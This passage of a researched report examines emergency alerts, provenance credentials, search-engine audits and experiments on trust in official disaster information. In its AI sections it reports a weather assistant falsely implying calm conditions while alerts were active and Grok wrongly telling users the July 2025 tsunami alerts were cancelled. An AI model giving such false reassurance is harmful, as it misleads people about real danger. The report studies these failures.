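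The training rules do little to fix this. Before a jurisdiction can use IPAWS, one person must take a two-hour online course and one must show that they can send a message. Agencies must also send a monthly test, but it can say as little as "Test, Test, Test". Sutton wants national standards and software that prompts the writer for missing elements. Prompts seem easier to start with, because an official under pressure will see them while writing.

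Some alerts never reach people who need them. RAND researchers said on The Alerting Authority, a podcast Sutton hosts, that a 2023 national test reached 91% of Americans and that rural residents were among those more likely to miss it. Users can also switch off most alerts. Texas had the highest opt-out rate in the RAND study. It also issues the most AMBER Alerts, which are for abducted children, and routinely sends them statewide. Sutton sees a close connection between the two but doesn't claim it is proven that alert fatigue causes the opt-outs. Someone who opts out because of alerts in one state will also miss alerts when traveling in another.

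Alerts can also go to the wrong people. In January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near one wildfire to phones across the county, which has nearly ten million residents.

People can't reply to an alert to ask questions. A Marlbeck resident who has to leave may want to know which bridge is safe, whether the shelter takes dogs and when the road will reopen. An alert can include a link, but the linked page has to exist and be up to date. Agencies also seldom send a message when the danger has passed, according to *Are we safe yet?*, a University at Albany study of post-alert messages. People who hear nothing more will search online, and by then rumors and synthetic pages may have filled the results.

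### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill." There was no missile. A state emergency worker had sent a live alert during an exercise and, in a later statement to investigators, reported having believed the attack was real.

The system worked as designed during Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. An authorized agency sent the message, the gateway accepted it, and the carriers delivered it. Authentication correctly identified the sender but did not check whether the warning was true. Requiring a second person to confirm each alert would have been a better safeguard, and Hawaii adopted that rule afterward.

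The correction was slow because the state had not prepared one. Officials cancelled the alert within minutes, but this only stopped further transmission and did not tell people who had already read the warning that it was false. The agency announced on Facebook and Twitter at about 8:20 that there was no threat. Governor David Ige did the same a few minutes later, and afterward admitted that he had not known his Twitter login. Phones did not receive a correction until 8:45, 38 minutes after the first alert. Until then, people who wanted to check the warning had to rely on social media, news reports or a call to someone who knew.

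### Event pages, social accounts and rumor pages

An agency can gather information about an event on a single web page, which has room for more detail than a phone alert. NOAA's *#Isaias resources* (2026), which the US weather and ocean agency posted on October 7, brought together forecasts and satellite imagery for Hurricane Isaias, preparedness advice, and links to national centers and seven local forecast offices. Officials, reporters and search engines could all point to that one address.

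A single page with a clear date at the top also helps readers tell apart storms that share a name. Atlantic hurricane names repeat every six years unless forecasters retire them, and an earlier Isaias struck North Carolina in August 2020. Someone searching for "Hurricane Isaias" in October 2026 could therefore find genuine pages about the 2020 storm.

Agencies can make mistakes when they publish quickly. On NOAA's Isaias page, the link to a coastal flooding dashboard still had the name of Hurricane Milton, from 2024, in its web address, and the address for the Weather Service's main X account contained a stray dot. Agencies have good reason to reuse an old page as a template, but somebody needs to test every link before a storm arrives.

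Agencies can post warnings quickly on social media, but the platform can change its terms. In spring 2023 Twitter began limiting automated posts, allowing about 50 a day on its free tier. The Weather Service relied on automation to post its warnings and could exceed that limit on a busy day of storms. In April the National Tsunami Warning Center announced on its account that it could no longer post every alert as it was issued. Weather Service staff could still post by hand, but each warning took minutes. In early May, Twitter restored free automated access for verified public services that posted weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notices. Phone alerts and weather radio continued throughout, so the limits mainly affected people who relied on Twitter for warnings.

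An agency also needs an audience before the emergency begins. In Governing's *How Emergency Agencies Can Manage a Storm of Misinformation*, written after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the software engineer Lucas Hansen advises building a social media presence over years. Erica Bornemann, who worked in Vermont's emergency management agency for 17 years, says that if officials go more than a day without a press conference in a large disaster, someone else will tell the story instead.

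Rumor pages answer specific false claims, and FEMA's gives reporters and aid workers statements to quote. It probably helps fewer people directly, because they must doubt a rumor and think to check with FEMA. Survivors of the Maui fires who believed the rumor that FEMA would seize their homes had little reason to trust its denial. Working through partners the community already trusts, as Bornemann recommends, seems more likely to reach them.

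### How AI enters the agencies' own work

After Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an Alabama meteorologist contacted Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, about an inaccurate graphic that a county emergency manager had made with an AI chatbot and published. It showed where the storm might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, to the Alabama coast. Myers told Bittle that the manager had been trying to get people to focus on the risk to the county.

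The graphic came from an official source, as did the Weather Service's map of invented Idaho towns. Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts believe its use is already pervasive in state and local departments. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than requiring a meteorologist to check every generated map, because it gives them a reason to hide that they used AI.

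Snair and colleagues describe staff rewriting the same warning for short and long phone alerts, broadcasts, commercial messaging systems and social media, each with its own limits. Language models are tempting for this work because they can quickly shorten a text and remove jargon, but someone has to supply the facts, such as which side of the canal the smoke is on. Hundreds of companies sell AI tools to emergency managers, and the Markle Foundation commissioned RAND to map what was available.

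Researchers are also preparing data to train models to write warnings. *CrisiText*, a dataset released in October 2025, contains 100,000 "good" warnings for nearly 18,000 scenarios and 300,000 deliberately flawed ones with a poor tone, poor instructions or both, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The labels reflect the prompts that produced the messages, so they do not show whether people would act correctly on them. The prompt for the good messages also told the model to avoid alarming terms, which may not be right for every warning.

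In a February 2025 trial in Austin, Texas, University of Texas researchers ran AI-written and human-written Facebook advertisements about emergency preparedness. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reports that the AI versions caused more concern, while the human versions made people feel safer. The researchers thought too much reassurance might weaken people's motivation to prepare. Viewers also often rated the AI messages as more credible. The trial didn't test how people would respond to an urgent evacuation order. The team was also building a multilingual chatbot for the city and found that AI translation struggled with regional variations and words that had no English equivalent.

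*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Trust rose further when the two agreed. When they conflicted, people tended to follow whichever gave the higher warning level, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. A false AI warning could therefore lead people to act even when the official warning was less severe. Together with the Austin trial, this suggests that AI can help word warnings but that a named public body should still issue them.

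Official alerts can also improve what an AI system tells people. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real Weather Service alerts through a weather-preparedness assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, using 69 cases in which an alert was active. Without access to the alerts, and with a neutral prompt, the assistant implied that conditions were calm in 26 cases. Telling it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help, and it implied calm in 31 cases. When it could see the alerts, it gave no false reassurance.

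Access to the alerts alone did not make the assistant safe. Under a neutral prompt, it raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases where no alert was active, and the working product's full instructions reduced that to zero. The system also treated Weather Service test messages as real, which CAP's status field is meant to prevent. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, since the study covered only one and a single person labeled all the responses. The main result probably does carry over, because supplying the alerts produced such a large gain.

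### What domains and provenance credentials prove

Someone who sees a warning online needs a way to check where it came from. NOAA's Isaias page carries the standard US government banner, which explains that a .gov address belongs to an official government organization and that the padlock shows a secure connection to the site. This is a good, quick test for a page, but it doesn't establish that the content is correct. Many genuine local agencies also use other addresses. Marlbeck's fire department, for example, could have a .org address.

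A web address also stays behind when someone copies an image. A hurricane map with NOAA's logo on it may come from NOAA or from anyone who can paste a logo. Provenance credentials, which are signed data attached to a file, address this problem. The main standard for pictures and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and it works roughly like this:

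- The camera or software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and bundles it with details such as the tool used and any edits.
- It signs the bundle with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a named person, company or device.
- A viewer's software computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If someone has altered the file without adding a new signed entry, the two fingerprints no longer match.

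A valid credential shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether its contents are true. If the Alabama county had signed its sting jet graphic, the credential would have identified the county and might have recorded the use of AI, but the winds on the map would still have been wrong. A viewer also has to know that the name on the certificate belongs to the agency in charge. For weather warnings, the World Meteorological Organization's register of alerting authorities could help confirm this.

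Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without one, and some platforms strip attached data when they compress an upload. The C2PA standard allows an invisible watermark that can lead back to the original credential, but only if the viewer's app looks for it. A missing credential therefore proves very little, since a resident's genuine flood video will often lack one and anyone making a fake can strip its credential.

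Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, found that social media platforms had made little use of C2PA credentials. Beaty wants platforms to display them prominently in a crisis and agencies to publish signed images and signed all-clear messages. Agencies may do better to start with the all-clear, because they control it and seldom send it. During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled. A signed all-clear would have given people and software something definite to look for, but it would help only if platforms kept the signature attached and AI assistants checked for it.

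Many countries still lack the more basic channels. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, counted only 38 countries using cell broadcast in the third quarter of 2026. It estimated that around 140 countries had no inclusive mobile warning system, although mobile networks covered 98.9% of the world's population. In August 2026, the WMO (2026) asked its members to implement CAP and to update the register with their official warning providers.

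## Audits of whether official sources came first

Search results in an emergency depend on ranking systems that companies describe only in outline. Researchers can't inspect these systems, so they audit them by sending chosen queries and recording the results. Since 2020 they have audited search during a pandemic, a war and an election, and have checked how platforms labeled false posts about disasters.

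### How an audit works

Rogers (2025), in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms*, traces the audit method to studies of discrimination in housing and loan applications. If a lender treats two applicants with matching files differently, outsiders learn something about its rules without reading them. Search audits use browsers in place of applicants.

An audit of search results about the Marlbeck fire might start with the query "Marlbeck fire toxic smoke." A researcher sets up forty browsers with no history and the same location, runs the search in all of them at once, and saves each page of results. Two people then sort every result by its source, such as the fire department, the regional newspaper or an advertising site, and settle any disagreements. If the official notice comes first in thirty of the forty browsers, the search engine put it first 75% of the time for that query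 at that time.

Using many identical browsers matters because engines partly vary their results by chance. To measure the variation, researchers compare the lists that two browsers received. The Jaccard index divides the number of pages on both lists by the number of pages on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 when two lists contain the same pages and 0 when they share none. It ignores order, which matters a lot in an emergency. Suppose one Marlbeck resident sees the fire department's notice, then the newspaper, then an article recommending the bridge, and a neighbor sees the same pages in reverse. The Jaccard index is still 1. Rank-biased overlap instead compares the top result, then the top two, then the top three. The two residents share nothing at the first step, half at the second and everything at the third, so a simple average gives 0.5. Researchers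 often give the top places extra weight, which would lower the score further.

An audit records what a search engine returned, but not why it returned those results or whether anyone read them. Researchers choose the queries, and frightened people may word theirs differently. Most audits rate the source rather than the page, so an outdated health ministry page scores as well as a current one. Audits that use browsers with no history miss personalization based on past use, but this is probably a smaller problem for web search. Dabran-Zivan, Baram-Tsabari and colleagues (2023), in *Is COVID-19 a hoax?*, cite an earlier finding that Google personalized only 11.7% of its results. Audits also go out of date quickly. When Robertson and colleagues repeated a large set of Google searches after about five months, only about a third of the web addresses still appeared for the same query.

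### "Coronavirus" on six search engines

Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) audited six search engines for *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19* on February 26, 2020, two weeks before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. They divided 200 automated browsers among Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu. The browsers searched for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese, and each collected about 50 results.

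The researchers sorted the 20 most frequent English results on each search engine by type of source. Healthcare organizations supplied almost half of the results on Bing, but less than a quarter on Google, Yandex and Yahoo. Google favored government websites, such as those of city councils, and Yahoo favored recent reports from established news media. Yandex's top results included alternative media such as coronavirusleaks.com.

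These categories only roughly match official sources. "Healthcare" covers both the WHO and private clinics, and "government" covers any agency, including councils with no special knowledge of the virus. The figures therefore don't show whether Bing or Google did more to put official sources first, though both probably did better than Yandex. The figures also leave out Google's SOS Alert for the virus, which was already running, so Google's users may have seen WHO material before any ranked link.

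Chance and the choice of engine both made a large difference. Any two engines had less than 25% of their results in common, except DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which shared almost half. Identical browsers on the same engine also received different lists. On Google, and to some extent on Bing, the top ten stayed fairly stable and most of the variation came further down, where few people look. On DuckDuckGo and Yandex the top ten varied as well, so two neighbors running the same search could have seen different first pages by chance.

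Results for "coronavirus" were more volatile than those for an established subject such as "US elections." Makhortykh and colleagues suspected that the engines were testing different orders to see which ones users preferred, and had little data on past behavior for a new topic. The researchers asked whether engines should suspend random variation in a public emergency. There is a good case for doing so in the top few places, where people look for instructions. Lower down, some variation could surface a new official page like Marlbeck's that might otherwise never appear.

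### Conspiracy searches in several languages

Millions of people searched for the neutral word "coronavirus," but someone who has heard a rumor is more likely to search for the rumor itself.

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues tested three COVID-19 conspiracy theories on Google: that 5G phone networks cause the disease, that it is a hoax, and that it is a biological weapon. They searched in English, Arabic, Russian and Hebrew from ten countries, and native speakers graded the first ten results. Nearly 40% of Russian results supported the conspiracy theory, compared with 18% of English results. In English, 52% of results offered high-quality scientific information, the largest share in any of the four languages. Average quality was also significantly higher in English than in Russian or Arabic. Two likely causes are a shortage of good pages in Russian and Arabic and poor ranking of the pages that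 exist, but the audit can't separate their effects.

Search language seems to affect results more than the searcher's location. For *Googling in Russian Abroad* (2023), Toepfl and colleagues collected 8,800 Google results in November 2020 from Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Germany and the United States. Their four queries ranged from "COVID-19" to "COVID-19 truth" and "COVID-19 conspiracy theories." Russian-language searches gave a similar picture of the pandemic in every country except Ukraine. In a local disaster, a Russian speaker in Berlin might therefore see pages written for readers in Moscow, with little information about which Berlin streets to leave.

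Google may still be one of the better engines for searches about conspiracy theories. *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* (2021) compared it with Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Yandex on six queries, including "qanon" and "flat earth." In March and May 2021, every engine except Google consistently returned pages promoting conspiracy theories among its top results.

Search engines can promote false stories when governments are among the sources, as an audit from the war in Ukraine shows. In *Algorithmically Curated Lies*, Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues studied the false story that the United States was funding dangerous biological laboratories in Ukraine. On June 21 and 22, 2022, they searched for "ukraine biolabs" in four languages on Google, Bing and Yandex, using browsers in France, Germany and Switzerland. Overall, 33% of Google's results, 44% of Bing's and 70% of Yandex's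 promoted the story or mentioned it without debunking it. Counting bare mentions is a strict standard, but even without them, Google's results differed greatly by language. In English, German and Ukrainian, between 77% and 84% of its results debunked the story. In Russian, only 27% did, and 64% promoted it.

All three engines favored news outlets, and the researchers think this preference explains much of the gap. In English or German, it tends to bring up newsrooms that have checked the story. In Russian, the largest outlets are mostly under state control, and Kremlin-sponsored media supplied 43% of Google's results. A system that favors size and reputation can therefore promote propaganda even if no one manipulates it.

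Official websites rarely appeared in the results, and some of them spread the story. Only Google returned government sites in every language, and they made up between 0.5% and 11.5% of its results. Its most frequent sources of false claims included the site of Russia's parliament, the Duma, and a petition site run for Ukraine's president, where members of the public had called the laboratories "factories of death" and demanded their closure. A search engine that treats the president's web address as authoritative may treat public posts there the same way.

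### Google's warning banners

Google has used three banners to warn searchers about data voids. A low-relevance banner warns that few pages match the query, a low-quality banner warns that some results may not be reliable, and a third warns that results are changing quickly. Google's announcements explained the banners only briefly, so Robertson and colleagues studied how often they appeared.

They needed a very large set of queries because the banners are rare. They gathered 1.4 million from social media posts that linked to a page of search results, a common way of telling followers to look something up. They then ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner in each wave, and at least 98% of those banners, allowing for rounding, were about relevance. The other figures were far smaller:

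| Wave | Queries with a low-quality banner | Result pages the researchers' model judged to need one | Result pages with low average site quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0.021% | 1.16% | 0.83% |
| March 2024 | 0.015% | 0.44% | 0.72% |
| September 2024 | none | 0.72% | 0.63% |

For the third column, the researchers trained a model on the queries that had received low-quality banners, along with the sites and page titles in their results. They counted a page as a low-quality data void if the model was at least 90% confident that it deserved a banner. This gave 58 times as many voids as banners in the first wave and 29 times as many in the second. The model learned from Google's own choices, so it extends Google's standard to similar pages and isn't an independent test of quality. As a check, the last column uses published reliability scores for websites, with a cutoff of 0.5 on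 a scale from 0 to 1, and gives similar totals.

The low-quality banner appeared inconsistently even when it was in use. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries that had received it in October 2023, running them about every four hours for more than two weeks. More than half never produced the banner again, and only 40 produced it every time. It also never appeared when a query restricted the results to one website. A post could therefore send followers to a search for "covid vaccine detox" limited to naturalnews.com, a site with a reliability score of zero, and they would see no warning.

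The low-quality banners stopped appearing in August 2024. Google updated its ranking systems that month, but there is little evidence that better results made the banners unnecessary. Average site quality across all queries rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 between the first and last waves. Among queries that had shown the banner in both earlier waves, average quality fell from 0.627 to 0.619 after the banner disappeared. The researchers concluded that Google had either switched the system off or made it extremely cautious.

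The researchers' estimate that people encounter 38.5 million low-quality data voids a day on Google is much weaker. It assumes that ordinary searches resemble the ones people share on social media, and the researchers note that their queries aren't representative. Most of the queries were in English, and they ran every search from one location.

Marlbeck most needs the banner for fast-changing results, which appeared for two queries in each of the first two waves and ten in the third. These low counts may not mean much, because the queries came from posts made between 2006 and 2023 and most of the events behind them were long over. To learn how reliably Google shows this banner in the first hour of an emergency, researchers would have to search while the news was breaking.

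### YouTube's panels and search results

The fact-checking organization Science Feedback, in *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation*, examined how many misleading videos carried one of YouTube's information panels. It started with 3,547 videos that professional fact-checkers had found to contain misinformation. When it collected data in October 2023, 2,607 of them were no longer available, more than 800 because YouTube had removed the video or closed the account. The remaining 940 together had about 1.1 billion views.

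Of those 940 videos, 350 (37%) carried a panel, but they drew only 15% of the views. Videos without a panel averaged more than three times as many views as those with one. An analyst reviewed 100 of the videos without a panel, all in English or French and each on a single subject, to find out why they lacked one. For 26 of them, YouTube already had a suitable panel but had not shown it.

If that share held for all 590 videos without a panel, YouTube failed to show a relevant panel on about 150 of them and showed one on roughly seven in ten of the videos for which it had one. The larger problem was that YouTube had too few panels. Three of them, on COVID-19, its vaccines and climate change, made up 96% of those found. A new local emergency would have no panel, however well YouTube matched panels to videos.

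Science Feedback also argues that viewers probably come to ignore panels that are generic and appear on reliable videos too. That is plausible, but Science Feedback didn't test it. The EU's disinformation code asks YouTube to publish how often people click on panels, which would provide some evidence. YouTube had reported only how often the panels appeared, which was more than four billion times in the EU in the first half of 2023.

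YouTube did better at putting established sources first in its search results, at least during an election. In the volume Rogers edited, Jurg, Romano and Rieder examined the top 20 results in the Netherlands, Germany and France from May to July 2024, around the European Parliament elections. They used two queries, one about how to vote and one about how to vote against immigration. Public broadcasters supplied the most videos in the Netherlands and Germany, while older private news companies were more prominent in France. The anti-immigration wording changed the mix only slightly. In 2018, Rieder and other researchers had found that creators who worked only on YouTube consistently outranked mainstream media on controversial subjects, so YouTube's results appear to have changed a good deal.

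Findings from election audits don't fully apply to emergencies, because broadcasters have months to prepare for an election. Broadcasters are also authoritative sources, not official ones. Favoring trusted channels didn't guarantee useful videos either, since the results included sports and Eurovision clips unrelated to voting.

The audit also covered YouTube's funding panels. Channels with a panel accounted for 91% of the public broadcasters' videos, but there was no clear pattern to which channels lacked one. Turkey's state broadcaster had panels on its English, Russian and Arabic channels but not on its French one. Two Dutch regional broadcasters had none, although a regional station may be the one covering a flood. Users who set YouTube to Danish, Finnish, Greek, Portuguese, Catalan, Basque or Galician saw no panels at all.

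In its own account of the elections, YouTube reported that its election features had appeared more than 1.1 billion times in the EU, but it did not show whether anyone learned anything from them. Outside researchers can query YouTube's data service to check such claims. However, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by design*, ran eleven searches on it every week for six months and found major problems with its completeness and consistency. Results gathered through a browser, like those from the three countries, are closer to what viewers see.

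### False posts about disasters

Social media feeds are harder to audit than search because each user sees something different. Auditors can instead collect posts already known to be false and check how platforms treated them, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did for storms, fires and floods in July 2025. The Center is a campaign group that says it aims to raise the "economic and reputational costs" for platforms that help spread hate and disinformation.

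*Extreme Weather* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined 100 false or misleading posts each from X, YouTube and Meta (Facebook and Instagram together). The posts dated from April 2023 to April 2025 and had 221 million views in total. Two researchers had to agree that each post was false or misleading and find a reliable source that contradicted it. Meta had put a fact-check on two posts, X had a Community Note on one, and YouTube had corrected none. YouTube showed a general panel on 59 videos, often with a link to a United Nations page about climate change. This rate is higher than the one Science Feedback found, probably because this sample was mostly about a subject for which YouTube already had a panel.

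The sample can't show what share of the posts people saw during a disaster was false, because the researchers took only the most-liked posts from people and organizations on a list of climate change deniers and did not count accurate posts. The method may also understate how often platforms add corrections, since a corrected post may attract fewer likes and be less likely to make the top 100. Some of the posts argued about whether climate change makes storms worse, which matters for policy but wouldn't put anyone in immediate danger.

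The report also compared audiences on X during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones published 44 false or misleading posts about the fires, which had 408 million views. Relevant posts from ten large news outlets had about 148 million, and those from ten emergency organizations, including FEMA and the Los Angeles Fire Department, had about 33 million. The researchers found the news posts by keyword and think they slightly overcounted them, which would make the real gap larger. Jones's posts also had more views than the report's entire 300-post sample, so selecting that sample by likes apparently missed some of the most-viewed posts.

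Even so, these figures only count views on X, and many residents got evacuation orders by phone alert, television or a knock at the door. The comparison also doesn't support the popular summary in Hughes (2025), *Conspiracies about extreme weather spread faster than life-saving alerts on social media*, because the researchers added up views and didn't measure how fast anything spread.

### Which searches worked best

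The audits suggest that plain questions about well-known subjects get better answers than rare or leading ones, as one would expect. Most of this evidence comes from comparing studies that used different queries, dates and ways of grading. Robertson and colleagues offer some support within a single study, where low-quality banners were more common when a query contained words linked to conspiracy theories and when Google estimated that few pages matched it. Marlbeck's residents would be badly placed, because their question is plain but leads into a data void. None of these search audits tested a small town's emergency in its first hour.

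The evidence that English works best is more mixed. Google's English results were better than its Russian results in both the COVID-19 and biolabs audits, and better than its Arabic results in the COVID-19 audit. But in the biolabs audit, Google returned pages debunking the story slightly more often in German and Ukrainian than in English. Across the three engines, the odds of meeting a page that promoted the story instead of debunking it were 64% lower in Ukrainian than in English. This may be partly because Ukraine has many fact-checkers. If so, an emergency agency can improve the results in a language by publishing in it. A county with many Arabic speakers would benefit from preparing an Arabic evacuation page before a fire, because an English notice may not reach people who search in Arabic.

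## Experiments on whether people use and believe official information

Even if a search engine puts the Marlbeck fire department's notice first, residents still have to open it, believe it and act on it. Researchers have studied the first two steps in experiments that randomly assign people to see different things, so any difference between the groups probably comes from what the researchers changed.

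### Choosing among search results

People tend to click results near the top of the page, but they don't seem to trust them more for being there. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) ran three online experiments with 3,196 people in the United States. Each person saw an imitation search page with a COVID-19 question and ten results in random order. They clicked the result they would use, then rated the trustworthiness of one or more results from 1 to 5. Some pages included a false result among the top three.

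The odds of a click on an accurate result fell by 16% with each position down the page. In the first experiment, an accurate result in first place had a 22% chance of being clicked, about double the chance under random clicking. Trust ratings did not vary with rank. Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked it, and the false result did not lower their trust in the accurate ones.

So people who reached a fire department's notice in sixth place would still find it credible, but fewer people would reach it. An unfamiliar website name may do more damage than a low ranking. In the second experiment the researchers attached accurate text to little-known websites, and average trust in accurate results was 2.81, compared with 3.41 in the first. They caution against comparing the two directly because the participants and dates differed, and they had also reworded the question. But many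 Marlbeck residents have probably never visited their fire department's website, so its unfamiliar name could lower their trust too.

The false results were also easy to spot, because the researchers had picked ones that people in a pretest recognized as false. More people would probably believe two articles that look like ordinary local news and recommend the river bridge.

### Corrective graphics

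Official bodies also publish corrections for people to share. Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, tested a WHO graphic explaining that a hot bath does not prevent COVID-19, because body temperature stays about the same. In May 2020 they showed 1,596 Americans a screenshot of a Facebook feed. One group saw only unrelated posts, and another also saw a post recommending hot baths as protection. The other four groups saw the WHO graphic, posted by the WHO or an unknown user, either on its own or in reply to the false post.

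All four versions reduced the belief that a hot bath raises body temperature. None immediately changed the belief that a hot bath prevents COVID-19, and that belief matters more for behavior. In the comparison group, about 56% already thought the prevention claim was at least probably false, so there was less to correct. Only 17.5% thought the same of the temperature claim, which is slightly true. Studies that Vraga and Bode cite found a rise of 0.5 to 1.0°C.

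A week later, three of the four graphic groups were still less likely than the comparison group to believe the temperature claim. The exception was the group that saw an unknown user post the graphic on its own. However, Vraga and Bode found no significant difference between graphics posted by the WHO and by the unknown user at either stage. They suspect this is because the graphic carried the WHO's name whoever posted it. A Marlbeck resident who shares a picture of the fire department's notice might be about as persuasive as the department. A forged notice with the department's logo might be too, although the experiment did not test forgeries.

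Other people can also undermine an official message. *Understanding the Relationship Between Official and Social Information About Infectious Disease* (2021) describes an experiment at a European university in which 186 participants answered questions about hepatitis C over ten rounds. They saw graphics made to resemble public health material, as well as answers that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to three other participants. People learned the most from the graphics, and accurate answers from the supposed peers also helped. There were preliminary signs that repeated wrong answers weakened what people had learned, but the sample was small. If that finding holds, an agency needs to repeat its notice for as long as a false rumor circulates.

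### Vaccine messages as advertisements

Agencies can pay for advertisements when they can't rely on people to share their messages. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomized experiments on COVID-19 vaccine advertisements that 174 health organizations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. Meta showed the advertisements to some users and withheld them from others, then surveyed a sample of both groups. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people.

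On average, the advertisements raised the share of favorable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. The researchers multiplied that effect by the campaigns' reach and estimated that they had influenced about 11.6 million people, at $3.41 each. The effect varied by question:

| Survey question | Favorable answers at baseline | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know where to get vaccinated locally? | 57.5% | +1.23 |
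| How safe is a vaccine for people like you? | 50.1% | +0.62 |
| Is the advertiser a trustworthy source on vaccines? | 36.5% | +0.12 (not significant) |
| How likely are you to get vaccinated? | 51.7% | +0.10 (not significant) |

The advertisements were most effective at informing people where to go, which an evacuation notice must also do. They did not detectably change trust in the advertiser, so an agency probably can't use advertising to build trust once a crisis has begun. Even the largest effect would be only about 110 more people informed in a town of 9,000.

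Athey and colleagues also estimated a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, but this is much less certain. They had no vaccination records for the people surveyed, so they relied on the link between survey answers and vaccination rates across US counties. One author worked for Meta, and Meta paid for another's work on the paper.

An agency would struggle to tell whether its own campaign had worked. The average experiment had 1,861 survey responses, enough to reliably detect only changes of about six points or more, roughly ten times the average effect.

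Advertising may do even less for people who already follow unreliable sources. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a trial of four advertisements on X meant to change which accounts the followers of misinformation accounts chose to follow. The advertisements appeared 28,582 times and drew 296 clicks, about 1%. The researchers judged them ineffective because the click rate was low and not everyone who clicks goes on to follow an account.

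### Searching to check a false story

Media literacy campaigns often advise people to look up a suspicious story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching can make people more likely to believe misinformation. In five experiments, Americans judged popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. The researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online before judging. In studies 2 to 4, the same people judged each article before and after searching.

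| Study | Articles | Increase in the share who rated a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The articles from study 2, months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | COVID-19 articles, up to 72 hours old | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old, with Google searches recorded | 10.7 points |

In study 2, 17.6% of those who had rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false.

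Data voids are the likely explanation. In study 5, a browser extension recorded the results each person saw. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief rose among people who saw a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Google's results were not randomly assigned, so other differences between these people may explain part of the gap.

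The words people searched for helped lead them into the voids. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine." Of the searches that included both words, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did. A Marlbeck resident who pastes the headline about chlorine and the river bridge into a search engine may find two articles that agree and take that as confirmation.

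The finding has two weaknesses. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When the researchers kept only the articles with a clearer verdict, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked. The data also come from 2019 to 2021, and search has changed since.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect, as 104 people rated false videos less credible after searching online. Those ratings compare the same people before and after, so being asked to think again may have lowered them. Topic alone doesn't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues' fourth study was also about COVID-19. More likely, searching helps when good pages address the exact claim and hurts when none do, as in the first hour in Marlbeck.

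### Warnings that lower trust in accurate pages

The wording of a warning banner for a data void matters. In their third experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues used questions on which medical sources disagreed, such as whether to wear two masks. About a third of the 1,200 participants saw no banner, a third saw Google's notice that results are changing quickly, and a third saw the researchers' own banner, which warned that the sources' reputations were unknown.

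The researchers' banner lowered average trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47, while Google's had no effect. Too few people rated the false results to show whether the banner lowered trust in those too. If it lowered trust in both equally, it would not help people choose between them. The loss of trust wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the websites were unfamiliar.

Google's notice therefore seems harmless, though the experiment didn't show that it helps. A banner that named the agency in charge might work better because it wouldn't make people doubt that agency's page, but that also needs testing.

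### AI summaries and the click that doesn't happen

People may be less likely to reach official pages when their search results include an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. The study could not establish cause and effect, and the researchers reconstructed the results pages in April, so some people may have seen different results.

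*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,065 Americans, most of whom were assigned either to ordinary Google Search or to a version in which a browser extension hid the AI Overviews. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who did not. With the overview, 72% of these searches led to no outside clicks, compared with 54% without it. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding the overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with Google or how easily they felt they found information.

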